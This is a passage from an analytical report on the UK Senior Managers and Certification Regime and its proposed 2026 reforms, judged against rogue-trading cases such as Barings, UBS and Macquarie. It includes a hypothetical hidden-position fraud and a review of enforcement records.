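The designated role closest to the trading floor is head of a key business area. The PRA applies it to the person running a division with at least £10 billion of assets and more than a fifth of the bank's or its group's revenue. The head of a smaller division may instead hold an FCA role called "other overall responsibility", for people who run part of the business but hold no other designated role.

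A candidate normally needs a regulator's approval before starting in one of these roles. The bank first checks the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and the regulator then decides whether it agrees. It can refuse, or approve the candidate with conditions or a time limit. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) reports that the median decision took 28 days in the winter of 2025–26, down from 62 a year earlier.

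The main exception is that someone can fill a temporary or reasonably unforeseen vacancy without approval. Until April 2026 they could do so for up to 12 weeks. Since then the bank has had 12 weeks to submit an application, after which the regulator has up to three months to decide. An unapproved person could therefore run a bank's back office for almost six months, although most decisions are faster. The PRA now applies the senior manager conduct rules to anyone filling in. The October proposals would extend the application period from 12 weeks to 18.

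A larger change would replace approval with notification for some roles. The bank would carry out the checks itself and then tell the regulator whom it had appointed. The PRA's list of these roles includes the head of internal audit, the head of a key business area and the chairs of the risk, audit and remuneration committees. Chief executives, finance chiefs, risk chiefs, board chairs and heads of operations would still need approval. According to the Legal 500 article *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), the PRA's changes are expected to cut applications for approval by about 43 per cent.

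Notified managers would have the same legal duties as approved ones, as HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) confirms, but the bank would lose an outside opinion on the candidate. For rogue trading, this loss matters most with the head of a trading division, who profits from the traders' success, and the head of internal audit, who has to test whether that success is real. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about unsuitable appointments, and a minority of respondents to the Treasury's consultation feared that firms would make such appointments under internal pressure.

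The regulators could still insist on approval in exceptional cases, for example if they had serious concerns about a bank's governance, but they would have to know about the problem first. Approval is probably not the part of the regime that does most to curb rogue trading, since the old approved persons regime also vetted people on entry but did little to hold them accountable afterwards.

### Recording who answers for what

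A bank must give each of its senior managers a clear set of responsibilities. Some come from the regulators' list of prescribed responsibilities. They include controls against financial crime, the integrity of the bank's financial information and the independence of internal audit. A bank that trades with its own money must also make one senior manager responsible for that trading.

The prescribed list does not cover everything a bank does, so the FCA also requires banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity, business area and management function. Two people may share a responsibility only where there is a good reason, such as a job share, and each is then accountable for all of it. Under this rule, at least one manager at Barings could not have claimed that someone else was responsible for supervising Leeson.

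Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the bank submits with the application for approval and revises after any significant change. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, a single document that sets out its reporting lines, its committees and who holds each responsibility. A regulator reads the statement to learn what one person is responsible for, and the map to check that every activity has someone responsible for it.

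Since April 2026 banks have been able to submit revised documents within a six-month window, and need to send only the latest version. Under the October proposals they would no longer submit revisions. Firms would keep a record of changes and retain old statements for six years, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

Six years would be enough for most investigations, but Daiwa's trader hid his losses for eleven years and Sumitomo's for about ten. A bank might no longer have the statements from the years when such a fraud began. The regulator would also depend on the bank's own copy. After a large loss, executives may disagree about who was responsible for a control, and a document the regulator received before the loss is better evidence than one the bank produces afterwards.

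The FCA also wants to remove nine prescribed responsibilities. It would keep those for financial crime, clients' assets and compliance with the senior managers regime, as well as oversight of outsourced internal audit at some firms. The PRA would shorten its own list.

The FCA would also abolish the "other overall responsibility" role and a similar one for the British branches of foreign banks, because the regulators think firms have used them as a catch-all. This proposal is less prominent but could matter more for trading floors. The responsibilities would pass to other senior managers, so the head of a medium-sized trading division might no longer be a senior manager, and a more distant superior would answer for the division. Adoboli's desk was in the London branch of a foreign bank, so the change would cover desks like his.

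According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), the FCA would let firms rely more on delegation and management layers to show who is accountable. Having fewer senior managers with wider responsibilities would be cheaper to administer, but the person who sees a desk's profits every day is better placed to question them than a superior who sees a quarterly summary. Some of the Treasury's respondents warned that removing too many roles could leave gaps or overburden the people who remain.

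### Certification and checks on traders

Traders are rarely senior managers. Most of those who could cause a large loss fall under certification, which covers people who trade with the bank's money, deal with clients or oversee trading algorithms, along with their managers. The bank must assess each of them before they start and every year afterwards, and it issues a 12-month certificate to those it finds fit and proper. It must give anyone it refuses written reasons, and that person cannot do the job. Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK Senior Managers And Certification Regime* puts the total at about 139,000 people in June 2025.

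A bank that hires a senior manager or a trader must also ask for references from every employer of the past six years. Employers inside the regime must answer in a set form and disclose any breach of the conduct rules that led to disciplinary action and any finding that the person was not fit for the job. If they discover serious misconduct later, they must send a correction.

The April reforms made only small changes here. They removed some overlapping certifications, and the FCA (2026) extended the validity of criminal record checks for senior managers from three months to six.

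In October the FCA proposed to abolish certification. Banks would no longer have to identify certified roles, assess the people in them every year or obtain these references for them, and the public directory of certified staff would close. The PRA would also end certification but would require banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that people in the affected roles have integrity and a good reputation. Banks would still have to check a trader's honesty and competence on appointment, and again whenever they had reason to.

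If a trader receives a final written warning for exceeding his limits and then applies to another bank, the new bank must currently ask about his record and the old one must disclose the warning. Under the proposals, the new bank could still ask, but the old one could give only his job title and dates of employment. Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) notes that firms could instead use ordinary employment references, which need not contain the same information.

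The yearly assessment would also end. Many of the firms that responded to the Treasury thought this would be no loss, and several described the certificate as a formality. A manager who believes in a trader's profits will probably sign it. But an annual certificate would have required somebody at UBS to decide that Adoboli was fit to trade, even with his breaches of compliance rules on file.

The main cases all came before certification, so they do not show whether it works. They offer some support for checks on appointment. Leeson had failed to disclose an unpaid court debt when Barings tried to register him as a dealer in London. Barings let the application drop, and he went on to trade in Singapore. References from other employers would probably have revealed nothing about Kerviel or Adoboli, however, because both moved to trading from support jobs within their own banks.

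The regulators' main argument for ending certification is cost. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) puts the annual saving at £133 million, the largest item in a plan to cut yearly compliance costs of £434.5 million by about 53 per cent. The saving is about £960 a year for each certified person. If a hypothetical 10,000 of them were traders who could cause a very large loss, certifying them would cost about £9.6 million a year and would pay for itself if it prevented one £1 billion loss in a century.

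Nobody knows whether certification achieves even that, but the calculation suggests treating traders differently from, say, mortgage advisers. The FCA accepts that its plan could introduce risk and, according to Macfarlanes, has asked whether to keep certification for a smaller set of roles, along with some of the reference requirements. If it kept only one of the two for traders, references would be the better choice, because they give a new employer facts it cannot easily discover itself.

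### The conduct rules

All bank staff except those in jobs such as catering and cleaning must follow the individual conduct rules. They must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, cooperate openly with regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards of market conduct. Since 2023 the FCA has also required staff who deal with retail products to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A trader who enters a false trade breaks the rule on integrity, and a supervisor who ignores obvious warnings may break the rule on skill and care.

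Senior managers have four further rules. They must:

1. take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is controlled effectively
2. take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with the regulators' requirements
3. take reasonable steps to delegate only to appropriate people, and oversee them effectively
4. disclose appropriately any information of which the regulators would reasonably expect notice

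The fourth rule goes further than the general duty to cooperate by requiring senior managers to volunteer information to the regulator. A finance chief who discovers a £400 million gap in a trading desk's accounts, for example, cannot wait for the regulator's next inspection or stay silent to spare the bank embarrassment. If this rule had existed in New York in 1995, it would have applied to the Daiwa executives who hid their trader's confession.

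The October proposals would keep the rules but change the requirements around them. Banks must currently take all reasonable steps to ensure that staff understand how the rules apply to their own jobs. They would instead have to tell staff which rules apply and what happens to anyone who breaks them. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) reports that the FCA has suggested renaming what is left the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime".

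Regulators would also hear less about misconduct by junior staff. Banks now report breaches that lead to a formal written warning, but for most staff the FCA would raise the threshold to a final warning or dismissal. Firms would have up to 14 months to report. For people who used to need certificates, firms would still have to tell the PRA within seven business days about a suspension, a dismissal or a cut in pay. None of these rules leads to a report if the bank disciplines no one, as with Adoboli's desk at UBS.

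### The duty of responsibility

A regulator can penalise a senior manager for breaking a conduct rule, or for being knowingly concerned in a breach by the bank. The duty of responsibility is a third route, and it does not require the manager to have known anything. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA must prove four things, and section 66B sets the same test for the PRA:

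1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The bank broke a regulatory requirement, or continued to break one, during that time.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator has to prove all four on the balance of probabilities. If it succeeds, it can fine or publicly censure the manager, or suspend or restrict their approval. It can also use a separate power to ban someone from the industry. Parliament has given the regulators six years from learning of the misconduct to begin a case, up from three.

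To satisfy the second element, the regulator must prove that the bank itself broke a rule, usually the requirement to have adequate controls, but it does not have to penalise the bank first. A trader's fraud is not enough on its own. If a trader defeats good controls through unusual cunning, the bank may have broken no rule, in which case its senior managers are not liable under this duty.

The main change from the law that the FSA used against Pottage is that the third element is easier to prove, because the statement of responsibilities usually settles who managed the activity. The fourth element is as hard to prove as it was then.

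### What counts as reasonable steps

The Act does not list the steps, but both regulators have published guidance on what they consider. The main ones are:

- reviewing the area on taking charge of it, and monitoring it afterwards
- obtaining adequate information about the business and questioning it
- delegating to competent people and checking their work
- following up known problems until someone has fixed them
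- seeking expert advice where it is needed
- giving the control functions enough staff and money
- ensuring an orderly handover when responsibilities change

The regulators consider what the manager knew or should have known at the time, the size and complexity of the business, how long the manager had been in the job, and how much time was available to act. The PRA cited the last two in April 2026, after one respondent to its consultation argued that it would be unreasonable to judge a temporary manager by the standard for a permanent one. The regulators use minutes, emails, recorded calls and the reports that the manager received as evidence.

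Parts of the FCA's guidance closely fit the Barings case. In it, the FCA criticises managers who do not adequately monitor highly profitable or unusual transactions. Managers should ask for explanations when a business is unusually profitable, when its profits are volatile or when it needs more funding than expected, and they should test any explanation that seems implausible.

The guidance also partly solves the problem of poor management information that the Pottage case raised. Regulators now look at whether a senior manager took steps to obtain adequate information, so one who tolerates bad reports can't rely on them as a complete defence. The regulator still has to show that a reasonable person in the job would have noticed how bad the reports were.

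How far a manager may rely on subordinates remains less certain. The FCA proposed further guidance on this in October. It will matter more if the regulators also reduce the number of senior managers, because those who remain will have to delegate more.

### A position hidden for eighteen months

Suppose the markets division of a large British bank brings in a quarter of the bank's revenue. A trader there has a limit of £50 million in share-index futures, but he builds up a position of £3 billion. He hides it by recording fake sales to another department, with settlement dates months away. The bank discovers the position after eighteen months, by which time it has lost £900 million.

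The investigation establishes the following sequence:

- **Month 1:** The bank installs a new computer system, and the daily matching of internal trades stops working for those with late settlement dates.
- **Month 6:** The desk's reported profit triples, although its reported risk has not changed.
- **Month 9:** The exchange asks the compliance department about the size of the position. Compliance forwards the trader's explanation.
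- **Month 10:** Internal auditors report that the matching has stopped and ask for a repair by month 12. Nobody makes it.
- **Month 12:** The head of operations leaves, and a successor takes over.
- **Month 18:** An accountant traces a cash demand from the exchange to the hidden position.

The bank has probably broken the requirement to have adequate controls, since an important check did not work for almost the whole period. The regulator then uses the responsibilities map to find out who managed each control that failed.

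| Senior manager | Responsibility on the map | What would help to clear them | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of markets | The trading desks and their supervision | A record of asking why profit had tripled, and of having someone outside the desk check the answer | The trader's own explanation |
| First head of operations | Matching and confirming trades until month 12 | Tests of the new system, and a funded repair plan after the audit | A written policy that requires daily matching |
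| Second head of operations | The same controls from month 12 | A review on arrival that found the overdue repair, followed by prompt action | The fact that the fault began before she arrived |
| Head of finance | Profit reporting and payments | Regular comparison of cash demands with recorded positions, with differences pursued | Accounts that balanced because of the false trades |
| Head of risk | Trading limits | A proposal to limit gross positions, taken to the board if the desk resisted | Reports that showed the net position within its limit |
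| Head of compliance | Questions from exchanges | A comparison of the trader's explanation with the exchange's figures | Proof that the bank replied on time |
| Head of internal audit | Independent testing of controls | A warning to the audit committee when the deadline passed | The original report, with no follow-up |
| Chief executive | The bank as a whole | Questions to the heads of risk and finance about the profit, and reasonable grounds for trusting the answers | A general instruction to obey the rules |

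The second head of operations did not cause the fault, and for her first few weeks she could reasonably say that she was still learning the job. But the regulator would ask what she did in the remaining months. If the handover note mentioned the overdue repair and she did nothing about it, the case against her might be stronger than the one against her predecessor, who had only two months between the audit report and his departure. If he left the problem out of the note, her position improves and his gets worse. He remains liable for his time in the job even though he has left the bank.

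The head of markets had a year to question the profit. Whether he met his duty depends on what he did about the warning signs, even if he says, truthfully, that the trader deceived him. If he asked the finance department to explain the increase and it gave him a detailed but mistaken answer, he has a good defence. He would find it hard to defend himself if he praised the desk and gave the trader a larger bonus.

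The chief executive would probably avoid sanction unless somebody had told him about the failed control or the exchange's question. As in the Pottage case, he may rely on specialists, but only if he takes reasonable steps to test what they tell him. A report from the head of risk isn't evidence of those steps if the chief executive never discussed it with anyone.

The head of finance could face a separate case over disclosure. If she learned of the missing money in month 17 and waited a month to see whether the position would recover before telling the regulator, she might have broken the fourth senior manager rule, however well she had run her department until then.

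Under the October proposals, the heads of markets and internal audit could have taken up their jobs without prior approval. The trader's yearly certificate, which would have come up for renewal at least once in the eighteen months, would no longer exist. The duty of responsibility would apply as before. But if the markets division had been too small to count as a key business area, its head might not have been a senior manager. The regulator would then have to pursue that person's superior, who could more plausibly claim to have relied on a competent subordinate.

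### The offence of causing a bank to fail

The criminal offence that the Parliamentary Commission recommended is in section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. It has been in force since March 2016 and applies to senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. The prosecution must prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that:

1. the senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the institution, or another in its group, would carry on its business, or failed to take available steps to prevent that decision
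2. the manager was aware at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail
3. the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position
4. carrying out the decision did cause the failure

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the offence. The regulators' October proposals cannot change it, because only Parliament can amend the 2013 Act.

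Most rogue trading cases would fall outside the offence. In the hypothetical, the bank survives a loss of £900 million, so nobody has committed it, however badly they behaved. Société Générale and UBS survived too. Barings did fail, and leaving Leeson in charge of the back office might count as a decision about how to run the business. But its managers thought his trading carried little risk, and a prosecutor would have to prove that they were aware of a danger to the bank.

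The offence requires awareness, which protects executives from prison for honest mistakes. It also makes someone who never asks about a trader's profits safer from prosecution than someone who asks, understands the danger and does nothing. The offence would cover an executive who discovers a hidden position and keeps it open in the hope of recovering the loss, if the bank then collapses. Regulators can impose only civil penalties on executives who could have discovered the position but did not look.

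## Has the British regime been enforced, and has it changed behaviour?

British regulators fined few senior managers in the SMCR's first ten years. Half of the main cases concern executives who misled the regulator or withheld information from it. Only two concern executives who managed part of a bank badly, and none involves a rogue trader.

| Executive | Conduct | Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
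| Jes Staley, Barclays (2018) | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | Individual rule on skill, care and diligence | £642,430 |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB (2023) | Relied on a supplier's assurances before a computer migration that went wrong | Senior manager rule 2, on reasonable steps to comply with requirements | £81,620 |
| Mr Hunter, Wyelands Bank (after April 2023) | Did not take reasonable steps as chief executive over four years | The PRA's conduct rules | £118,808 and a promise not to return to the industry |
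| Kristo Käärmann, Wise (2024) | Did not tell the FCA about a tax penalty | Senior manager rule 4, on disclosure | £350,000 |
| Jes Staley, Barclays (2025) | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA | Individual rules on integrity and openness; senior manager rule 4 | £1.1 million and a ban |
| Carlos Fuenmayor, BancTrust (2026) | Did not disclose American and Venezuelan action against him | Senior manager rule 4 and its predecessor | £99,600, under challenge |

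### Penalties for how executives did their jobs

In 2016, when Staley was chief executive of Barclays, the bank received anonymous letters about a recently hired executive who was a former colleague of his. He asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of them. The FCA and the PRA decided that he had a conflict of interest and should have kept out of the matter. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. The case has some bearing on rogue trading, because a colleague who suspects a trader may speak up only if management can't find out who did so.

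Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank with 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system run by SABIS, a sister company whose Spanish arm he had previously led. The move disrupted all 550 branches and affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took at least eight months to recover. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca centres on a letter that SABIS had sent two weeks before the move. SABIS wrote that it was confident the system was ready and referred to assurances from its own suppliers. Some tests were unfinished, and several of the assurances were closer to statements of good intention. Abarca told the board that it could rely on the letter, but he had not checked whether SABIS had tested its suppliers' assurances.

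The PRA found that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position, a test close to the one Pottage passed in 2012. It did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness. It set the fine at 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30 per cent because he settled. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the fine as the first penalty for breaching the senior manager conduct rules, and puts TSB's own fines for the failure at £48.5 million.

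Like the bank staff who dealt with Kerviel and Adoboli, Abarca made the mistake of accepting an explanation from the party he was supposed to be checking. He was a senior manager because he held the "other overall responsibility" role, which the FCA now proposes to abolish. Without that role, TSB would have had to give his duties to another senior manager, who might have known less about the supplier.

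The second such case concerned Wyelands, a small bank that the PRA publicly censured in April 2023 for failings in its risk controls, capital reporting and limits on large loans. Macfarlanes' *Second fine by PRA for breach of Senior Manager Conduct Rules* reports that the bank's former chief executive was fined and gave an undertaking that effectively keeps him out of regulated jobs. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* reports that at various times he had done some or all of the work of the chief executive, finance chief and risk chief. That made it unusually easy to establish who was responsible. In a large bank, the same failings would probably have involved several senior managers.

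Abarca and Hunter both settled, so no tribunal decided whether the PRA was right about what counts as reasonable steps. Pottage's case is still the best guide to how a court would treat an executive who contests that point.

### Penalties for keeping quiet

Disclosure cases are simpler to prove because the regulator needs to establish what the executive knew and when, and what he told the regulator, rather than how a competent person would have run a department.

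Staley's second case began with a letter that Barclays sent the FCA in 2019 about his relationship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved the letter, which said the two were not close. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) quotes emails in which he called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. He challenged the FCA's ban and fine in the Upper Tribunal and lost in June 2025. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) reports the tribunal's finding that he knew the letter was inaccurate and recklessly misled the FCA. The tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million, because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares he might otherwise have received (both figures are from CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision/FCA*, 2025).

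The other disclosure cases also concern executives' personal affairs. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, waited more than seven months to tell the FCA that the tax authority had penalised him for deliberately failing to report a capital gain. The FCA learned of it after a question from the media. Fuenmayor, who runs a small investment bank, did not promptly report that an American regulator had suspended him for 15 months. He has referred the FCA's decision to the Upper Tribunal.

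Two older cases are closer to the problem at Daiwa. In 2018 the PRA penalised two executives at the British securities arm of MUFG, a Japanese bank, for not telling the regulator about a possible American action against the group. Stephenson Harwood notes that the group's instructions not to inform the PRA did not excuse them. By the same reasoning, an executive in London who learned of a hidden trading loss could not justify keeping quiet because Tokyo had ordered it.

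The record therefore gives executives good reason to report a rogue trader they have found, but much less reason to look for one.

The FCA has also banned people for how they treated compliance. Mondaq's *UK FCA bans executive director for fostering a culture of non-compliance* discusses the director Garipoglu, whose company kept its compliance staff in London, cut off from the office where the problems arose. It also mentions the fund manager Crispin Odey, who challenged his fine and ban before the Upper Tribunal.

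### The duty that nobody has used

According to a law firm's article on Mondaq in May 2026, regulators had brought no case under the duty of responsibility. The round-up of recent enforcement in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), published that July, contains none either.

This matters less because senior manager rule 2 sets almost the same test. Under both the rule and the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that a senior manager did not take reasonable steps to keep part of the business within the rules. On the PRA's findings, it could probably have used the duty against Abarca. He was a senior manager, TSB had broken a requirement, his statement of responsibilities covered the contract with SABIS, and he had not taken reasonable steps. The PRA used the conduct rule instead, and would have gained little from the duty.

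A better measure of enforcement is how often regulators have used either route against an executive who failed to supervise. The table shows two such cases, both brought by the PRA. The Mondaq article concludes that the regime has worked well for defining responsibilities but has not noticeably increased how often regulators act against individuals.

### Macquarie: a rogue trader under the regime

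Travis Klein joined Macquarie, an Australian bank, as a graduate in Sydney in 2017. He moved to its London branch the following year and traded derivatives on freight, iron ore, steel and coal. From December 2018 he was a certified employee, so Macquarie had to assess his fitness every year.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Klein traces the fraud to June 2020. His freight trades were losing money, and his supervisors told him to reduce the risk and take on nothing new for two weeks. He thought there were too few buyers and sellers to do this within days. He entered invented trades that made the risk look smaller instead of asking for more time. He told the FCA he had not wanted to disappoint his supervisors and had expected the deception to last a day. It lasted 20 months and involved 426 invented trades. Macquarie lost about $57.8 million when it closed his real positions. Clients lost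 nothing, because the false trades existed only in the bank's own records.

Macquarie had controls of the kind that CEBS recommended in 2010, and Klein got past each of them. Every day the back office compared the trades in the bank's records with those at the exchange. At first Klein's false trades showed up as mismatches, and he cancelled the trades when somebody asked. A back-office colleague, talking about genuine trades that would reach the exchange later, had mentioned in a chat that a trade with a later clearing date would not appear as a mismatch. From late July 2020 Klein gave his false trades future clearing dates and kept postponing those dates.

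Another team compared each trader's estimate of his daily profit with its own figure. It had to investigate backdated trades only if their net effect exceeded $50,000. The team had told Klein the threshold when he asked. He could make very large changes with a small net effect by entering false trades that offset each other. On 23 November 2021 he cancelled one set of false trades and entered 23 more, creating over $50 million of backdated entries. The team accepted his explanation that a date had been wrong. For a similar reason, CEBS had asked banks to watch gross as well as net positions.

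A weekly report on cancelled, amended and backdated trades should have exposed Klein, since he accounted for 70 per cent of his desk's entries. Until May 2021 its summary left out trades cleared through an exchange. After that, the system automatically marked them as explained, on the assumption that the daily comparison with the exchange would catch any false ones. That comparison ignored trades with future dates, so each control relied on the other. Klein also sent the valuation team false market prices, altering at least 46 of the 73 broker quotes he supplied.

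Macquarie discovered the fraud on 23 February 2022, after the trader closed a false trade and reopened it the same day, which triggered a routine report of a breached limit. He confessed the next day. Macquarie (2024) correctly describes the trading as self-detected, but the bank had missed the pattern for 20 months and caught him through his own mistake.

The bank had also known about the weaknesses before he began. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Macquarie, two outside reviews had criticised its controls against unauthorised trading by January 2020, and internal auditors found related problems in February. The bank set up a repair programme called Project Papa, but gave it few dedicated staff and no clear plan for making decisions. A committee meant to oversee the weekly report did not meet regularly. The auditors did not begin a formal check on the programme until September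 2021, and they reported in January 2022, the month before the fraud was discovered. The FCA concluded that the bank would probably have caught Klein much earlier if it had made the repairs.

### Who paid for the Macquarie failure

The FCA fined Macquarie £13 million for failing to organise and control its affairs with reasonable care. The regulator started from 15 per cent of the £65.3 million that the desk had earned in London during the breach, took off 5 per cent, mainly for the bank's cooperation, and doubled the result because it thought the sum too small to be a deterrent. A 30 per cent discount for settling then reduced the fine from £18.6 million to £13 million. This was a little under a third of the trading loss, compared with about 2 per cent in the UBS case.

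The FCA banned Klein from the industry and stated publicly that he had acted without integrity. It would have fined him £72,600, but he proved that any fine would cause him serious financial hardship.

Neither notice records a penalty on a senior manager. Several senior staff at Macquarie did lose part of their profit share, but the bank itself decided whose to cut and by how much.

The facts are close to the hypothetical fraud in the previous section, including the overdue repair. The first two elements of the duty of responsibility would be easy to prove against a senior manager in charge of Macquarie's repairs, because the FCA had already established that the bank broke a requirement. The reviews had also put the bank on notice, whereas Pottage could say he had not been.

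The managers may have had a good defence, because they had commissioned a repair programme and a tribunal might have considered that a reasonable step even though the programme went badly. Responsibility may also have been divided between London and Sydney, since Klein traded in London but recorded his trades in a Sydney book. The notices don't explain why no action was taken against executives, so an outsider can't tell whether the FCA investigated them and found they had behaved reasonably, or decided the case would be too difficult.

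The case is discouraging for certification. At least one of Klein's annual assessments took place during the fraud and did not stop him. An assessor who relied on his reported results would have relied on figures he had falsified.

### What bankers report about their own behaviour

The PRA itself carried out the largest study of the regime's effects, *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed 140 firms and some of their senior managers, questioned its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and reviewed regulatory data. Of the senior managers who took part, 94 per cent thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better, and about 95 per cent of the firms agreed that it was having a positive effect.

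These figures are weak evidence because the respondents were the people whose behaviour the regime was meant to change, and the PRA, their own supervisor, was asking. A manager has little reason to tell the PRA that he takes no more care than before. The headline figures also rely on respondents' memories of the change, so they can't show how careful those people were in 2015.

The parts of the evaluation that rely less on opinion are less favourable. Banks were cutting executives' pay after things went wrong, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent. Firms made limited use of the procedure for reporting breaches of the conduct rules. The evaluation also found that managers' early nervousness about the regime had faded as they became familiar with it, which could mean that they now understood their duties or that they had stopped worrying about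 penalties.

Academic researchers have no stake in the regime's success, though they too have relied on what people in the industry tell them. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), by the legal scholars Hickman and Alan Brener, reports on interviews with senior people in the industry. Several thought that managers now took decisions more conscientiously, and some had seen more professionalism and clearer records of who decided what. Others described managers who avoided risk or called in lawyers to protect themselves. Because the interviewees could criticise the regime as well as praise it, the interviews are more informative than a survey in which almost everyone agrees, but they can't establish how common either reaction is.

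None of these studies compares firms inside the regime with similar firms outside it, although the regime's staggered start would have made that possible. Banks joined in March 2016, but most asset managers, brokers and other firms supervised only by the FCA did not join until December 2019. A researcher could have compared how quickly the two groups fixed faults their auditors had found. If banks had sped up in 2016 and the other firms only in 2020, the regime would be a likely cause. Insurers would make a poorer comparison because they had a similar regime of their own in the meantime. Such a study would need firms' internal records, which regulators can demand but academics usually can't.

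### Deterrence or weak enforcement?

Few penalties could mean that executives now behave well or that regulators rarely punish those who don't. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about which was true. Some thought the lack of enforcement was undermining the regime, while others thought the regime was meant to stop problems before they grew.

The PRA describes its approach as led more by supervision than by enforcement. Its supervisors reported that the regime gave them more influence over firms, because they could ask a named person to deal with a new risk. These requests leave no public record, even if they prevent a large loss, which is a fair reason not to judge the regime by its fines alone.

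However, deterrence does not explain the number of investigations. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The table contains only three FCA penalties on senior managers since that date, all concerning disclosure. If deterrence had left little to punish, the FCA should also have had little to investigate.

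Some of those 47 people may have shown that they took reasonable steps, perhaps because the regime had prompted them to. Others may have escaped because the evidence was poor or the FCA was short of staff, a problem that Hickman and Brener's interviewees raised. The FCA could help to show whether deterrence or weak enforcement is the better explanation by publishing anonymised reasons for closing each case. It could also report, for every bank it fined over weak controls, whether it investigated the senior manager responsible for them. Deterrence would be the better explanation if most of the managers had a documented record of asking questions and fixing faults, and weak enforcement would be if the FCA usually didn't investigate or dropped cases it could not prove.

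More penalties may follow. BCLP's *SM&CR 2.0* interprets a 2026 FCA publication as showing that investigations into senior managers make up a substantial part of the regulator's current work. But lawyers have predicted an increase before. In 2023 Macfarlanes expected more fines within one to two years, and a former FCA enforcement lawyer made a similar prediction after the Wyelands case, reported in GTR's *Banks to face greater scrutiny as PRA fines ex-Wyelands chief*.

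Penalties also arrive late. The PRA fined Abarca almost five years after TSB's computer failure, and Macquarie's fine took 33 months. An executive deciding whether to pay for a better control has to weigh a certain cost now against a small chance of a penalty years later, when he may have changed jobs. Abarca's fine was about a tenth of one year's income. A ban is more frightening, but the regulators imposed one, or its equivalent, in only two of the six cases in the table, and one of those was for misleading the FCA.

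On this evidence, weak enforcement explains the small number of penalties for bad supervision better than deterrence does. The regime may still have made many managers more careful. Macquarie is only one case, but its managers worked under the regime throughout, knew the controls were faulty and still did not get them fixed in time.

### What the regime costs

Firms' compliance costs are the easiest to measure, and the October proposals stem from the regulators' plan to halve them. Critics also worry that managers will keep records to protect themselves without managing any better.

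The legal test encourages managers to keep both useful records and purely defensive ones. A minute of a manager's question about a trader's profit, and of the answer, helps the next manager as well as the regulator, but a memo stating that the manager takes controls seriously is useful only for his legal defence. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees thought that this self-protection discouraged innovation. That complaint has less force in trading than it might in, say, payments technology, because the regime was partly intended to make trading more cautious.

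The predicted recruitment problem seems to have been small. Hickman and Brener were surprised to find little effect on hiring, and their interviewees did not confirm reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". Some interviewees thought that personal accountability put people off becoming non-executive directors. But a study of senior people in the industry could underestimate the problem, since it would miss anyone who had decided to work elsewhere. Slow approvals caused more trouble, especially for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries.

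The PRA's evaluation found a related concern that firms might put forward candidates who resembled their predecessors, expecting regulators to approve such candidates more easily. This could do harm on a trading floor, where the best person to question a profitable desk may be someone who did not build their career on that desk.

References have worked less well than intended. Employers fear that a former employee will sue over a bad reference, so some write vague ones. This weakens the case for keeping references rather than certificates if the FCA keeps only one of them for traders.

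### Similar regimes abroad

Several countries have copied the British idea of recording in advance which executive is responsible for what. They differ mostly in the penalties they attach to it.

Ireland's Individual Accountability Framework is the closest copy of the British regime, although it also covers all non-executive directors. *CD v CBI*, a recent case that Simmons & Simmons summarise, involved Ireland's older rules on whether executives are fit for their jobs. An executive of an Irish asset manager had not told the Central Bank of Ireland about an internal investigation into suspected gross misconduct at a British affiliate, because he thought it was too early to do so before the affiliate had reached a conclusion. The Central Bank banned him, but the High Court refused to confirm the ban because the procedure had been unfair. Regulators elsewhere also find such cases slower and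 more expensive to bring, because a personal penalty can end a career and courts therefore examine it closely.

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime in 2018 and has since replaced it with a broader one. Australian banks must hold back part of their executives' bonuses for several years. This addresses the problem of managers collecting bonuses on false profits before the loss appears. Hickman and Brener report some success in changing culture there, along with the familiar complaints about paperwork and fear.

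Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms since 2017 to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including risk management and the main business lines. It relies on its existing disciplinary powers over those managers. Singapore's version is less prescriptive and, according to Hickman and Brener, has no formal enforcement mechanism of its own.

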